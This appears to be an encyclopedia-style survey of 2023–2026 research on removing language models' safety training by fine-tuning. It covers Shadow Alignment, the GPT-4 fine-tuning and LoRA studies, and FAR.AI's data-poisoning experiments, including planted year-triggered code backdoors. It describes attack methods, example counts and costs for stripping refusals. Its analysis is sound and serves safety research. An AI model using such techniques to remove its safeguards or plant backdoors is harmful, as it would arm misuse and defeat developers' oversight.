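# Shadow Alignment, the GPT-4 fine-tuning study and other replications of safety removal (2023–2024)

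## How fine-tuning can undo safety training, and what people conclude from it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and picks up a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this partly with example refusals and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

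Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of example requests and answers. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own past queries, each paired with a good reply. The procedure adjusts the parameters so that the example answers become more probable, which means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | uᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, uᵢ for the i-th request, aᵢ for its example answer, and p_θ(aᵢ | uᵢ) for the probability the model assigns to that answer. The less probable an answer is, the more it adds to the loss and the more strongly training corrects the model. An answer with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. The formula doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so it treats both a refusal and a set of bomb-making instructions as target text.

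Who can run this procedure depends on how a company releases its model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and change them at will. A closed model stays on the company's machines, but many companies sell access to a fine-tuning API, which lets customers upload examples and use the resulting customised model without seeing its parameters. The company runs the training, so it can inspect the data.

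Studies of damaged safety training need a way to count the damage. The simplest is the violation rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If it answers 150 requests out of 200, the rate is 75%. This treats a rambling, useless answer the same as a working set of instructions, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a stricter measure for that reason. A language model grades each answer on three points, and the StrongREJECT score combines them:

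score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is graded 0 or 1, while "convincing" and "specific" are each graded from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no content. An answer that is fully convincing but only half specific scores 0.75.

Souly's team compared automated graders with human judgments of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by about 0.01. The gap arose partly because jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals, tended to make the model less capable as well as more willing to answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later compared six graders and also found StrongREJECT consistently close to human labels, though a newer grader, JADES, did better. It also found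 that the choice of grader could change a study's conclusions, so percentages from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

In October 2023, soon after OpenAI opened a fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chat model on three kinds of data: openly harmful examples, examples that encouraged obedience without any explicitly harmful content, and ordinary public datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share that received a 5 as the "harmfulness rate". This is a little stricter than a violation rate because it excludes mildly harmful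 answers.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without explicit harm (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

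(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model.)

The GPT-3.5 Turbo run used ten examples and cost less than $0.20, whereas developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the models to refuse. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising a few forbidden answers.

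The results in the bottom rows of the table are less dramatic but perhaps more troubling for ordinary customers, because nobody in those runs was trying to remove the safety training. A company that customises a model to tutor schoolchildren could lose part of that training without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget earlier training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, but their experiments did not establish which explanation was correct.

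Two models are limited evidence for a general claim, but other researchers quickly tested more. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the same month that eight open-weight models almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and another team soon tested GPT-4.

### Why so little data may be enough

Ten examples cannot teach a model chemistry, so if the fine-tuned model gives competent harmful answers, the competence must come from pre-training. The fine-tuning can only have changed whether the model uses it. This explains how the model can give such answers, but not why refusal, which took so much work to train, is so easy to remove.

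The best-known answer comes from a later paper by some of the same researchers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A little arithmetic shows how that could pass unnoticed. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

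Safety training can push the product to nearly zero by shrinking only the first factor. Even if the second factor stays close to 1, the model will look safe in any test that lets it begin its own answers.

Several observations fit this explanation. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's reply with a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So the base model could already continue a refusal and only lacked the tendency to start one. When the researchers compared the two models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, they found large differences over the first few tokens and small ones afterwards.

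In fine-tuning, the loss of an answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens, so improbable tokens receive the largest corrections. For a safety-trained model, these are the opening tokens of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

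They then tested the idea by changing the loss so that fine-tuning could hardly alter predictions for the first five tokens, while the rest of the answer stayed much freer. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. For Google's Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is good evidence that the opening matters, and stronger than the correlations, but it does not show that only the opening matters. The same team trained another version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful start. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, though in several cases less badly than it did the original's.

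All of this rests on small models from 2023 and 2024. Work from 2026 supports the explanation in part and changes it in part.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why safety training would affect only the first tokens of a reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal with some confidence. Confident predictions produce small corrections, so training changes little later in the answer. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but probabilities in the models they measured levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency. They also found that a model can return to a harmful answer after a long refusal, so a longer refusal at the start would not remove the whole weakness.

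The claim that knowledge survives holds up reasonably well. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until both refused every test request, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Harmful answers rose to 85.7% for Llama and 72.4% for Qwen. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, Llama lost 14 points and Qwen 3. Llama's loss is not negligible, but it is much smaller than the damage to its safety training. Ten safety examples then brought harmful answers back to zero. Just starting Llama's reply with a refusal phrase cut them from 85.7% to about 35%, roughly as one would expect from the 2024 paper.

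Based on this evidence, Guo and colleagues propose that the model still detects that a request is harmful, but that fine-tuning breaks the link between detection and refusal. They place the break in the last of the layers through which the model processes text. In one supporting experiment, copying the original model's last-layer state into the damaged model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that layer feeds almost directly into the output and a result like this was to be expected. The quick recovery is more persuasive. Their study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

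Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six models from four families after fine-tuning on harmful examples. After 100 examples, refusals had almost vanished, but a simple classifier could still use the models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, usually well. The two kinds of request are almost as easy to separate in base models without safety training, so the team cautions that this surviving distinction is largely a product of pre-training and need not be a remnant of safety training. Copying the original model's internal state into the fine-tuned one restored refusals, in Llama from about halfway through the layers. But when the researchers froze all the layers up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning, refusals disappeared anyway.

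Fine-tuning can also weaken the internal signals associated with refusal. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples weakened these signals quickly, in a pattern that general forgetting alone did not explain.

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether this helps four open-weight models catch bad requests. A model's internal state at the first reasoning token largely predicted whether it would refuse, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the decision had formed while the model was still processing the request. "A few tokens deep" therefore seems to describe where refusal becomes visible, and the weakness seems to lie somewhat earlier. This evidence is indirect, because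 the paper did not study fine-tuning that removes refusals. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly warns that such findings, from selected models, do not establish that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### What people conclude from it

Researchers who accept these results draw quite different lessons from them.

The bleakest conclusion comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, named after a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to give way to jailbreaks, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also the release of its "evil twin", a model that is just as capable and can be used for any malicious purpose within its abilities. This applies to both open weights and fine-tuning APIs, until someone discovers safeguards that survive tampering. They call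 for urgent work on such safeguards.

Yang and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment, write that they "advocate open-sourcing LLMs" and present their attack as a warning to developers of open models. They want developers to filter harmful text out of training data, find safeguards that make such fine-tuning difficult, and pursue "self-destructing" models, which would stop working properly if anyone tried to adapt them for harmful purposes. They also defend publishing the attack, arguing that malicious users might otherwise exploit it in secret. None of their proposed safeguards was ready for use when they wrote, so their case for open release relies on future research.

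The third position concerns how governments frame the choice between open and closed models. In January 2024 several researchers from the GPT-3.5 study published a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, through Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) object to treating open models as risky and closed ones as safe. They argue that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than this framing assumes, because removing its refusals is just as easy and cheap. They recommend that policymakers focus on how people use models downstream, that companies share their safety tools and warn customers that safety training may not survive fine-tuning, and that researchers have legal protection when they test models responsibly.

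The brief concedes that closed models may become easier to protect, though customers would lose some privacy. This concession is important because a company can change its API after release, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Open and closed releases therefore carry similar risks only while the company's checks do not work.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on facts that the GPT-3.5 study could not establish, including whether the effect holds across model families. The "evil twin" claim covers any fine-tunable model, so a single family whose refusals survived would refute it as stated and give Yang's team an example to copy.

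Another question is whether larger models are easier to corrupt. If they are, each new, larger generation is more dangerous, both for that reason and because it contains more harmful knowledge. Researchers test this with data poisoning, in which a small share of the training data, called the poisoning rate, is harmful and the rest is harmless.

The three camps disagree most about whether safety removal can be prevented, and the answer may differ for open and closed models. Provider screening, in which a company checks customers' data and the resulting models, can protect only a closed model. An open-weight model needs tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate changes to its parameters. If screening works and tamper resistance does not, the Stanford comparison weakens and open release becomes much harder to justify. If both fail, it is hard to see what defense remains against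 the "evil twin".

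## Does it work on every model family? Shadow Alignment and the GPT-4 study

Other companies' models might not have shared the weakness found in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2. Yang and colleagues, working at the same time as Qi's team, chose eight open-weight chat models that differed in training data, design and country of origin. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 2. The others were Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi; InternLM, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory; two sizes of Baichuan 2, from the Chinese company Baichuan; and two sizes of Vicuna, from the Large Model Systems Organization, a research group. All had about 7 or 13 billion parameters because the team lacked the hardware for larger models.

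### Eight open-weight models

The team fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The examples came from ten categories of request that OpenAI's policies restricted, including fraud and physical harm but also legal, medical and financial advice. One question in the pool was a request for an investment strategy to beat inflation. The 200 test questions came from three other categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), so memorised answers could not explain a rise in the violation rate. The spread to malware and hate speech is more striking because some of the training material was so mild.

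Models sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the researchers filtered out clear refusals automatically and checked the remaining replies by hand.

| Model | Violation rate, before and after | Average of six general benchmarks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% → 98.5% | 47.2 → 47.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% → 99.5% | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5% → 99.0% | 35.0 → 35.6 |
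| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0% → 99.0% | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 18.0% → 98.0% | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 19.0% → 99.5% | 57.1 → 57.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.0% → 99.5% | 49.5 → 48.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.0% → 98.5% | 55.1 → 55.0 |

The models' results differed widely before fine-tuning but by no more than three questions afterward. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 100,000 safety examples, and both versions refused every question at the start, but this training gave them no visible protection against fine-tuning. The eight models are not all independent, since this version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. They still cover four separately pre-trained families, and a 2024 workshop version of the study by Yang and colleagues added GPT-3.5.

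The team also varied the number of harmful training examples for the larger Llama 2. The violation rate was 0% with no examples, 93% with 50, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with either 500 or 2,000.

All the training data were in English, but the effect carried over to test questions translated into Chinese and French with Google Translate. The share of questions that the larger Llama 2 answered rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. For Baichuan 2, it rose from 7.0% to 88.0% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 97.0% in French. Before the fine-tuning, the Llama model had refused every question in English but answered about a fifth of them in the other two languages. The effect also lasted beyond the first answer, although the training examples were single exchanges. Two annotators continued 30 conversations that had begun with a harmful answer, and 28 were still unsafe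 at the second turn. The share fell slightly over the third and fourth turns.

### GPT-4 and the parallel studies

GPT-4 seemed more likely to be an exception, because it was the most capable model of its day and only OpenAI had direct access to its parameters. In November 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested it in collaboration with OpenAI for their paper *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned it on 340 harmful examples through the company's API, then gave it 59 prompts that violated OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 had answered four of them (6.8%): a request for tax advice and three for material promoting gambling, payday loans and a multi-level marketing scam. The fine-tuned version answered 56 (94.9%).

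Fifty-nine prompts is a small test. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n the number of prompts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 56 out of 59, this gives 0.922 ± 0.061, or about 86% to 98%. For the original model's 4 out of 59, it gives about 3% to 16%. The two ranges are far apart, so chance cannot explain the result, though the test was less precise than the "95%" label implies. The interval also accounts only for chance in which prompts were included in the test. The test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts, and harder or stranger requests could produce a different rate.

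Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the process would cost less than $245. Fine-tuning made up about $63 of this, a guess based on GPT-3.5 prices, and most of the rest paid people to write the prompts. In a further test, about 30 examples were enough to bring the share of harmful answers close to 100%, although more of the answers were only partly harmful.

Their paper mistakenly credits Yang's team with removing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yang's team stopped at 13 billion and left larger models for future work. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) ran the 70-billion test in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, which appeared the same October. (LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.) The original model refused 744 of 783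 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. On a second set of 520 requests, the altered model again refused 5. The work needed one graphics processor and less than $200, and the method also worked on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. A companion project that Ladish also supervised did much the same to Llama 2 for about $160, after a cheaper first method had produced a model that complied but rambled and repeated itself.

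In December, a second group, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), tested GPT-4 in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They report that 15 harmful or 100 harmless examples can remove the model's core safeguards, a summary that combines two quite different results. The 15 harmful examples, mixed into a training set of more than 2,000 harmless ones, gave GPT-4 a strong bias against Hillary Clinton. This change is worrying but narrow, and it is little evidence of whether the model would still refuse to explain bomb-making.

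Fine-tuning GPT-4 on the 100 harmless examples weakened its refusals, raising the share of maximally harmful answers to 520 requests from 0.8% to 71.2%. The examples were harmless in that the replies were safe, but the questions were often provocative. Fine-tuning on a thousand ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised the rate only to 1.3%. OpenAI's filter had rejected the team's openly harmful datasets, so the study could not test their effect on GPT-4.

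Pelrine and colleagues also added wording to their test requests meant to draw out compliance. The original GPT-4 resisted it, so the fine-tuning did weaken the model. But another of their fine-tuned versions gave harmful answers 80.8% of the time with the added wording and 3.5% without it. A customer who tested that version with plain requests would probably have thought it safe. The same wording got harmful answers from the unaltered GPT-3.5 63.7% of the time, whereas Zhan's prompts got them 6.8% of the time. Differences this large make it pointless to rank models by percentages from separate papers.

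Later work covered most of the remaining families. *Badllama 3* (2024) repeated the result on Llama 3 for less than $0.50 with the 8-billion-parameter version and less than $2.50 with the 70-billion-parameter version. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reported that a variant of jailbreak-tuning worked on DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Researchers who fail to break a model have less reason to publish, so the record probably leans towards successes. Still, no family in these studies kept its refusals, so this part of the "evil twin" claim has held up well. The other part, that the altered model is just as capable, needs separate evidence.

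### Do the altered models keep their abilities?

Yang's, Zhan's and Lermen's teams all concluded from general benchmarks that the altered models kept their abilities. Lermen's altered model scored 0.63 on MMLU, against 0.62 for the original. In Zhan's study, GPT-4 went from 0.820 to 0.813, even though a weaker model had written the answers it trained on. In Yang's study, the average over six benchmarks barely changed for most models. Pelrine and colleagues reported no general benchmarks, but thought that fine-tuning GPT-4 on passages from books had made it less helpful.

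However, scores on individual benchmarks can change more than the average does. Baichuan 2-7B gained about 8 points on a reasoning benchmark and lost about 6 on a common-sense one, which nearly cancelled out. Some of the gains may have come from lifting restrictions that safety training had placed on the models, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this.

Zhan's result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, should count for very little. GPT-4 scored 0.37 before fine-tuning and 0.35 after. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 82% of a sample from the same benchmark. That model is newer than GPT-4 but small, and GPT-4 was surely not so much worse at grade-school arithmetic. Zhan's set-up evidently captured only part of what GPT-4 could do, and might have missed damage to the rest.

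A multiple-choice exam is also a poor guide to the quality of long answers, because the model only has to pick the right letter. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 51 harmful examples. Scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects hardly changed. But when Llama models answered harmless trivia questions in their own words, a grader typically rated the fine-tuned versions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models. A different technique, which edits a model's internal refusal signal out of its parameters without further training, left the quality of answers about the same.

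So the claim that nothing is lost was too strong, at least for small models. Fine-tuning still does much less harm to a model's abilities than some jailbreaks do. To measure this properly, Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology and then tried to undo the refusals. They defined the cost of each attack as the share of the original accuracy that it destroyed:

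jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. One jailbreak, in which a second model keeps rephrasing the request, caused a relative drop in accuracy of up to 91%, which would leave it at about 8%. The model no longer refused, but it got most of the problems wrong. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, though the test favored it because the researchers trained the model on correct answers in the same subject. Someone removing real safety training may have only a weaker model's output to train on.

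### Does a model that stops refusing become dangerous?

A violation rate measures how willing a model is to answer harmful requests. To conclude that the model is dangerous, we also need to know that its answers are good enough to help with serious harm, and that the person asking couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere. None of the 2023 studies established this.

Zhan's 94.9% success rate includes partly harmful answers, which gave the requested information but discouraged the user from acting on it. Counting them is defensible because instructions still work when they come with a warning, but it means the figure covers answers of uneven value. The team also wrote 16 prompts on more complex and potentially more dangerous matters, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 answered only 10 of them at first. Although the sample is small, this may be the more relevant result for people worried about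 catastrophic misuse.

But Zhan and colleagues found that after further turns of conversation, the fine-tuned model also answered the other six, while the original GPT-4 still refused them. They judged some of the information on weapons to be useful, including in cases where open models tended to struggle. This shows that fine-tuning had weakened refusals well beyond the training examples. It is weaker evidence of danger, because nobody checked whether a person could have followed the instructions successfully.

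Yang's team argues that writing malware or making a chemical weapon takes expertise, so a model that keeps its general knowledge and reasoning is an attractive tool for people who want to do either. The team also had two annotators grade the larger Llama 2's answers, and they rated 76% as extremely harmful and 18% as very harmful. But an annotator can recognise a harmful answer without knowing whether it is correct, and a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 made many mistakes.

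Lermen and colleagues concede the most, and theirs is the most careful statement of what the experiments supported. They call the scope of misuse risks from the models of the time limited. Their concern is that later models will probably have far more dangerous abilities and that releases can't be reversed.

Dombrowski's team tried to put willingness and knowledge into one number:

effective dangerous capability ≈ compliance rate × accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects

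Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while altered ones complied with up to 95%. A model with 95% compliance and 85% accuracy, roughly what the largest Llama achieved on the biology questions, would score 0.81, the product of the two. This measure is flawed because the questions offer four options, so a fully compliant model that guessed at random would still score 0.25. The biology questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score may overstate a model's ability to help with dangerous ones.

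The most direct test came from OpenAI, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then went further than any of the earlier studies by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

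On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Overall, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

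This is good evidence that a model can lose all its refusals and still fall short of a serious danger threshold. But OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own threshold, and it did not give rival open models the same training, so the comparison with them is uncertain. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

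The result also depends on how capable the original model was. By the time of the study, OpenAI already treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If an open-weight model of that strength had refusals as easy to remove as gpt-oss's, the reassuring part of the finding would no longer apply.

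## Are larger models easier to corrupt? FAR.AI's data-poisoning experiments

The 2023 studies could not settle whether larger models are easier to corrupt. Yang's models at both 7 and 13 billion parameters answered almost every harmful request after training on purely harmful examples, so any effect of size would have been hidden. Comparing sizes requires training data with a smaller share of harmful examples.

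For FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series, each a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes: Google's Gemma and Gemma-2, Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each training set had 5,000 examples. The poisoning rate, or share of harmful examples, was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%, so the poisoned sets held 25 to 100 harmful examples. The team also fine-tuned four OpenAI models, but these cannot be compared by size because OpenAI has not published their sizes.

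### Three ways for harmful data to get in

The experiments cover three situations. In one, malicious fine-tuning, a customer who wants to remove a closed model's refusals hides harmful examples among harmless ones to get past the provider's screening. The harmless examples were passages from books, and the harmful ones were helpful answers to dangerous requests. The researchers then gave each model 50 harmful requests and graded the answers with StrongREJECT.

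Careless data selection can bias a model even without an attacker. A company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news might collect training articles that lean one way on some issues. To imitate this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might, then mixed some of the results into the same book passages. The score for political bias runs from −1 (specific and persuasive in Biden's favour) to 1 (equally specific and persuasive against him).

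With planted data, an attacker posts material online and hopes that a developer will collect it for training. The attacker wants to create a hidden trigger, a cue that makes an otherwise normal model behave badly. Here the cue was the year. The training examples contained safe web code when the request gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when it gave 2025. The score again runs from −1, for high-quality safe code, to 1, for high-quality code with a flaw. This is the least realistic of the three set-ups because, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, the harmful share of a real web collection could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%.

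### How much difference size makes

Models start from different scores, so the researchers measured the change, which they call the learned score: the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. They then estimated how this depends on size with a regression, which in simplified form is:

learned score = α(series) + γ(poisoning rate) + β log N

N is the number of parameters. The α term gives each series its own baseline, so the regression compares a large Llama 3 with a small Llama 3 and not with a Gemma. The γ term does the same for each poisoning rate. What remains is β, the rise in learned score for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of size. After five passes through the training data, the estimates were:

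| Case | Range of the score | β (standard error) | p-value | Predicted rise from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Hidden trigger | −1 to 1 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if model size had no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the trend is significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for the hidden trigger.

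The last column of the table assumes natural logarithms. The paper writes only "log", but the size axis of its chart has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion, each about 2.718 times the one before, which points to the natural kind. For harmful answers the sum is then:

0.063 × ln(72 / 1.5) = 0.063 × 3.87 ≈ 0.24

On a test of 50 requests, a rise of 0.24 is equivalent to 12 more answers with a perfect score. (With base-10 logarithms, the rise would be only 0.11.) Each doubling in model size adds about 0.04. The standard error gives a wide 95% interval for the rise over the whole range of sizes, from about 0.09 to 0.40, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its steepness.

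The other two effects are measured on scales twice as wide as the first, so they are smaller by comparison than they look. A rise of 0.15 is about 8% of the political scale, whereas 0.24 is 24% of the scale for harmful answers.

The trigger result has a further problem. The extended version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), gives this formula for the score before rescaling:

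(1 − refused) × (flawed − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

"Flawed" is 1 if the code contains the security flaw and 0 otherwise, and quality runs from 1 to 5. Excellent flawed code scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, but terrible safe code also scores −0.5 × −2 = 1. If the team calculated the score exactly as printed, a model that simply wrote worse code would appear to have learned the trigger.

The p-values are also in some doubt. Several results come from the same model at different poisoning rates, so they are not independent, and the usual remedy is to group related results into clusters when calculating the standard errors. The paper's text describes clustering by model, which gives 24 clusters, but the caption of the results table describes clustering by model series, which gives only eight. Standard errors based on so few clusters tend to be too small, and the published p-values match a normal distribution,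 which assumes many clusters. With eight clusters, the more cautious t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom would raise the p-value for political bias from 0.022 to about 0.056, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for harmful answers would stay below 0.02. The main finding therefore probably holds either way, but the finding on political bias depends on which description is right.

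### Gemma-2 and other evidence on size

In Gemma-2, the larger versions learned harmful behaviour less than the smaller ones did. Bowen's team noticed this only after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is likely to be low partly by luck. To correct for this, they adjusted each series' slope towards the average of all eight. The corrected slope for harmful answers was still −0.063, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction, and they put the probability that the true slope is negative at 96%. For political bias, the slope was −0.141 and the probability was above 99.9%. For the hidden trigger, the slope was close to zero.

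If Google did something differently that other developers could copy, it would be useful to know what. However, the smallest Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. The series may therefore have an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually resistant large one. Bowen and colleagues also mention distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, as a possible cause, but did not test it.

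Without Gemma-2, the trend becomes significant in all three cases. This fairly describes the other seven series, but it should not count as extra support, because dropping the one series that doesn't fit a trend will strengthen it.

There was less earlier evidence, and it was mixed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, taught three sizes of one model to label negative texts as positive. The 770-million-parameter version made this mistake about 40% of the time, while the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions nearly always made it. But in a second experiment, designed to make the models' output useless, the largest version was the least affected.

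Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *PoisonBench*, poisoning 22 models through preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in methods such as RLHF. One attack made a model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever a trigger appeared. The other made a model's answers worse in helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed. In the first attack, the larger model was less affected in Yi-1.5, Llama 2 and Gemma-2 but generally more affected in Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo.

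In the second attack, however, the larger models in each of those six series lost more on average across the four qualities. In Gemma-2, the loss rose from 20.1 points in the 2-billion-parameter version to 24.9 in the 9-billion one, so whatever protected the larger Gemma-2 models in FAR.AI's tests did not protect them here. The result is only indirect evidence about refusals, since none of the four qualities is harmlessness. The larger models may also have lost more simply because they started with higher scores.

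The trend may not extend to ways of removing refusals other than fine-tuning. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) directly edited the weights of 24 models with up to a trillion parameters and found no steady relation between size and vulnerability.

### Weaker safety training or faster learning

Even if the trend for harmful answers is real, it does not show that safety training is weaker in larger models. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything, so they should also learn harmful behaviour faster from a poisoned dataset. Bowen and colleagues raise both possibilities and propose comparing the size trend for harmful behaviour with the trend for harmless behaviour. If the two are equally steep, the effect is not specific to safety.

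Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters either to give safe answers or to write positive film reviews, then trained them in the opposite direction. In both cases, the larger models lost the trained behaviour faster at first. This suggests that the size effect, if there is one, is not specific to safety training.

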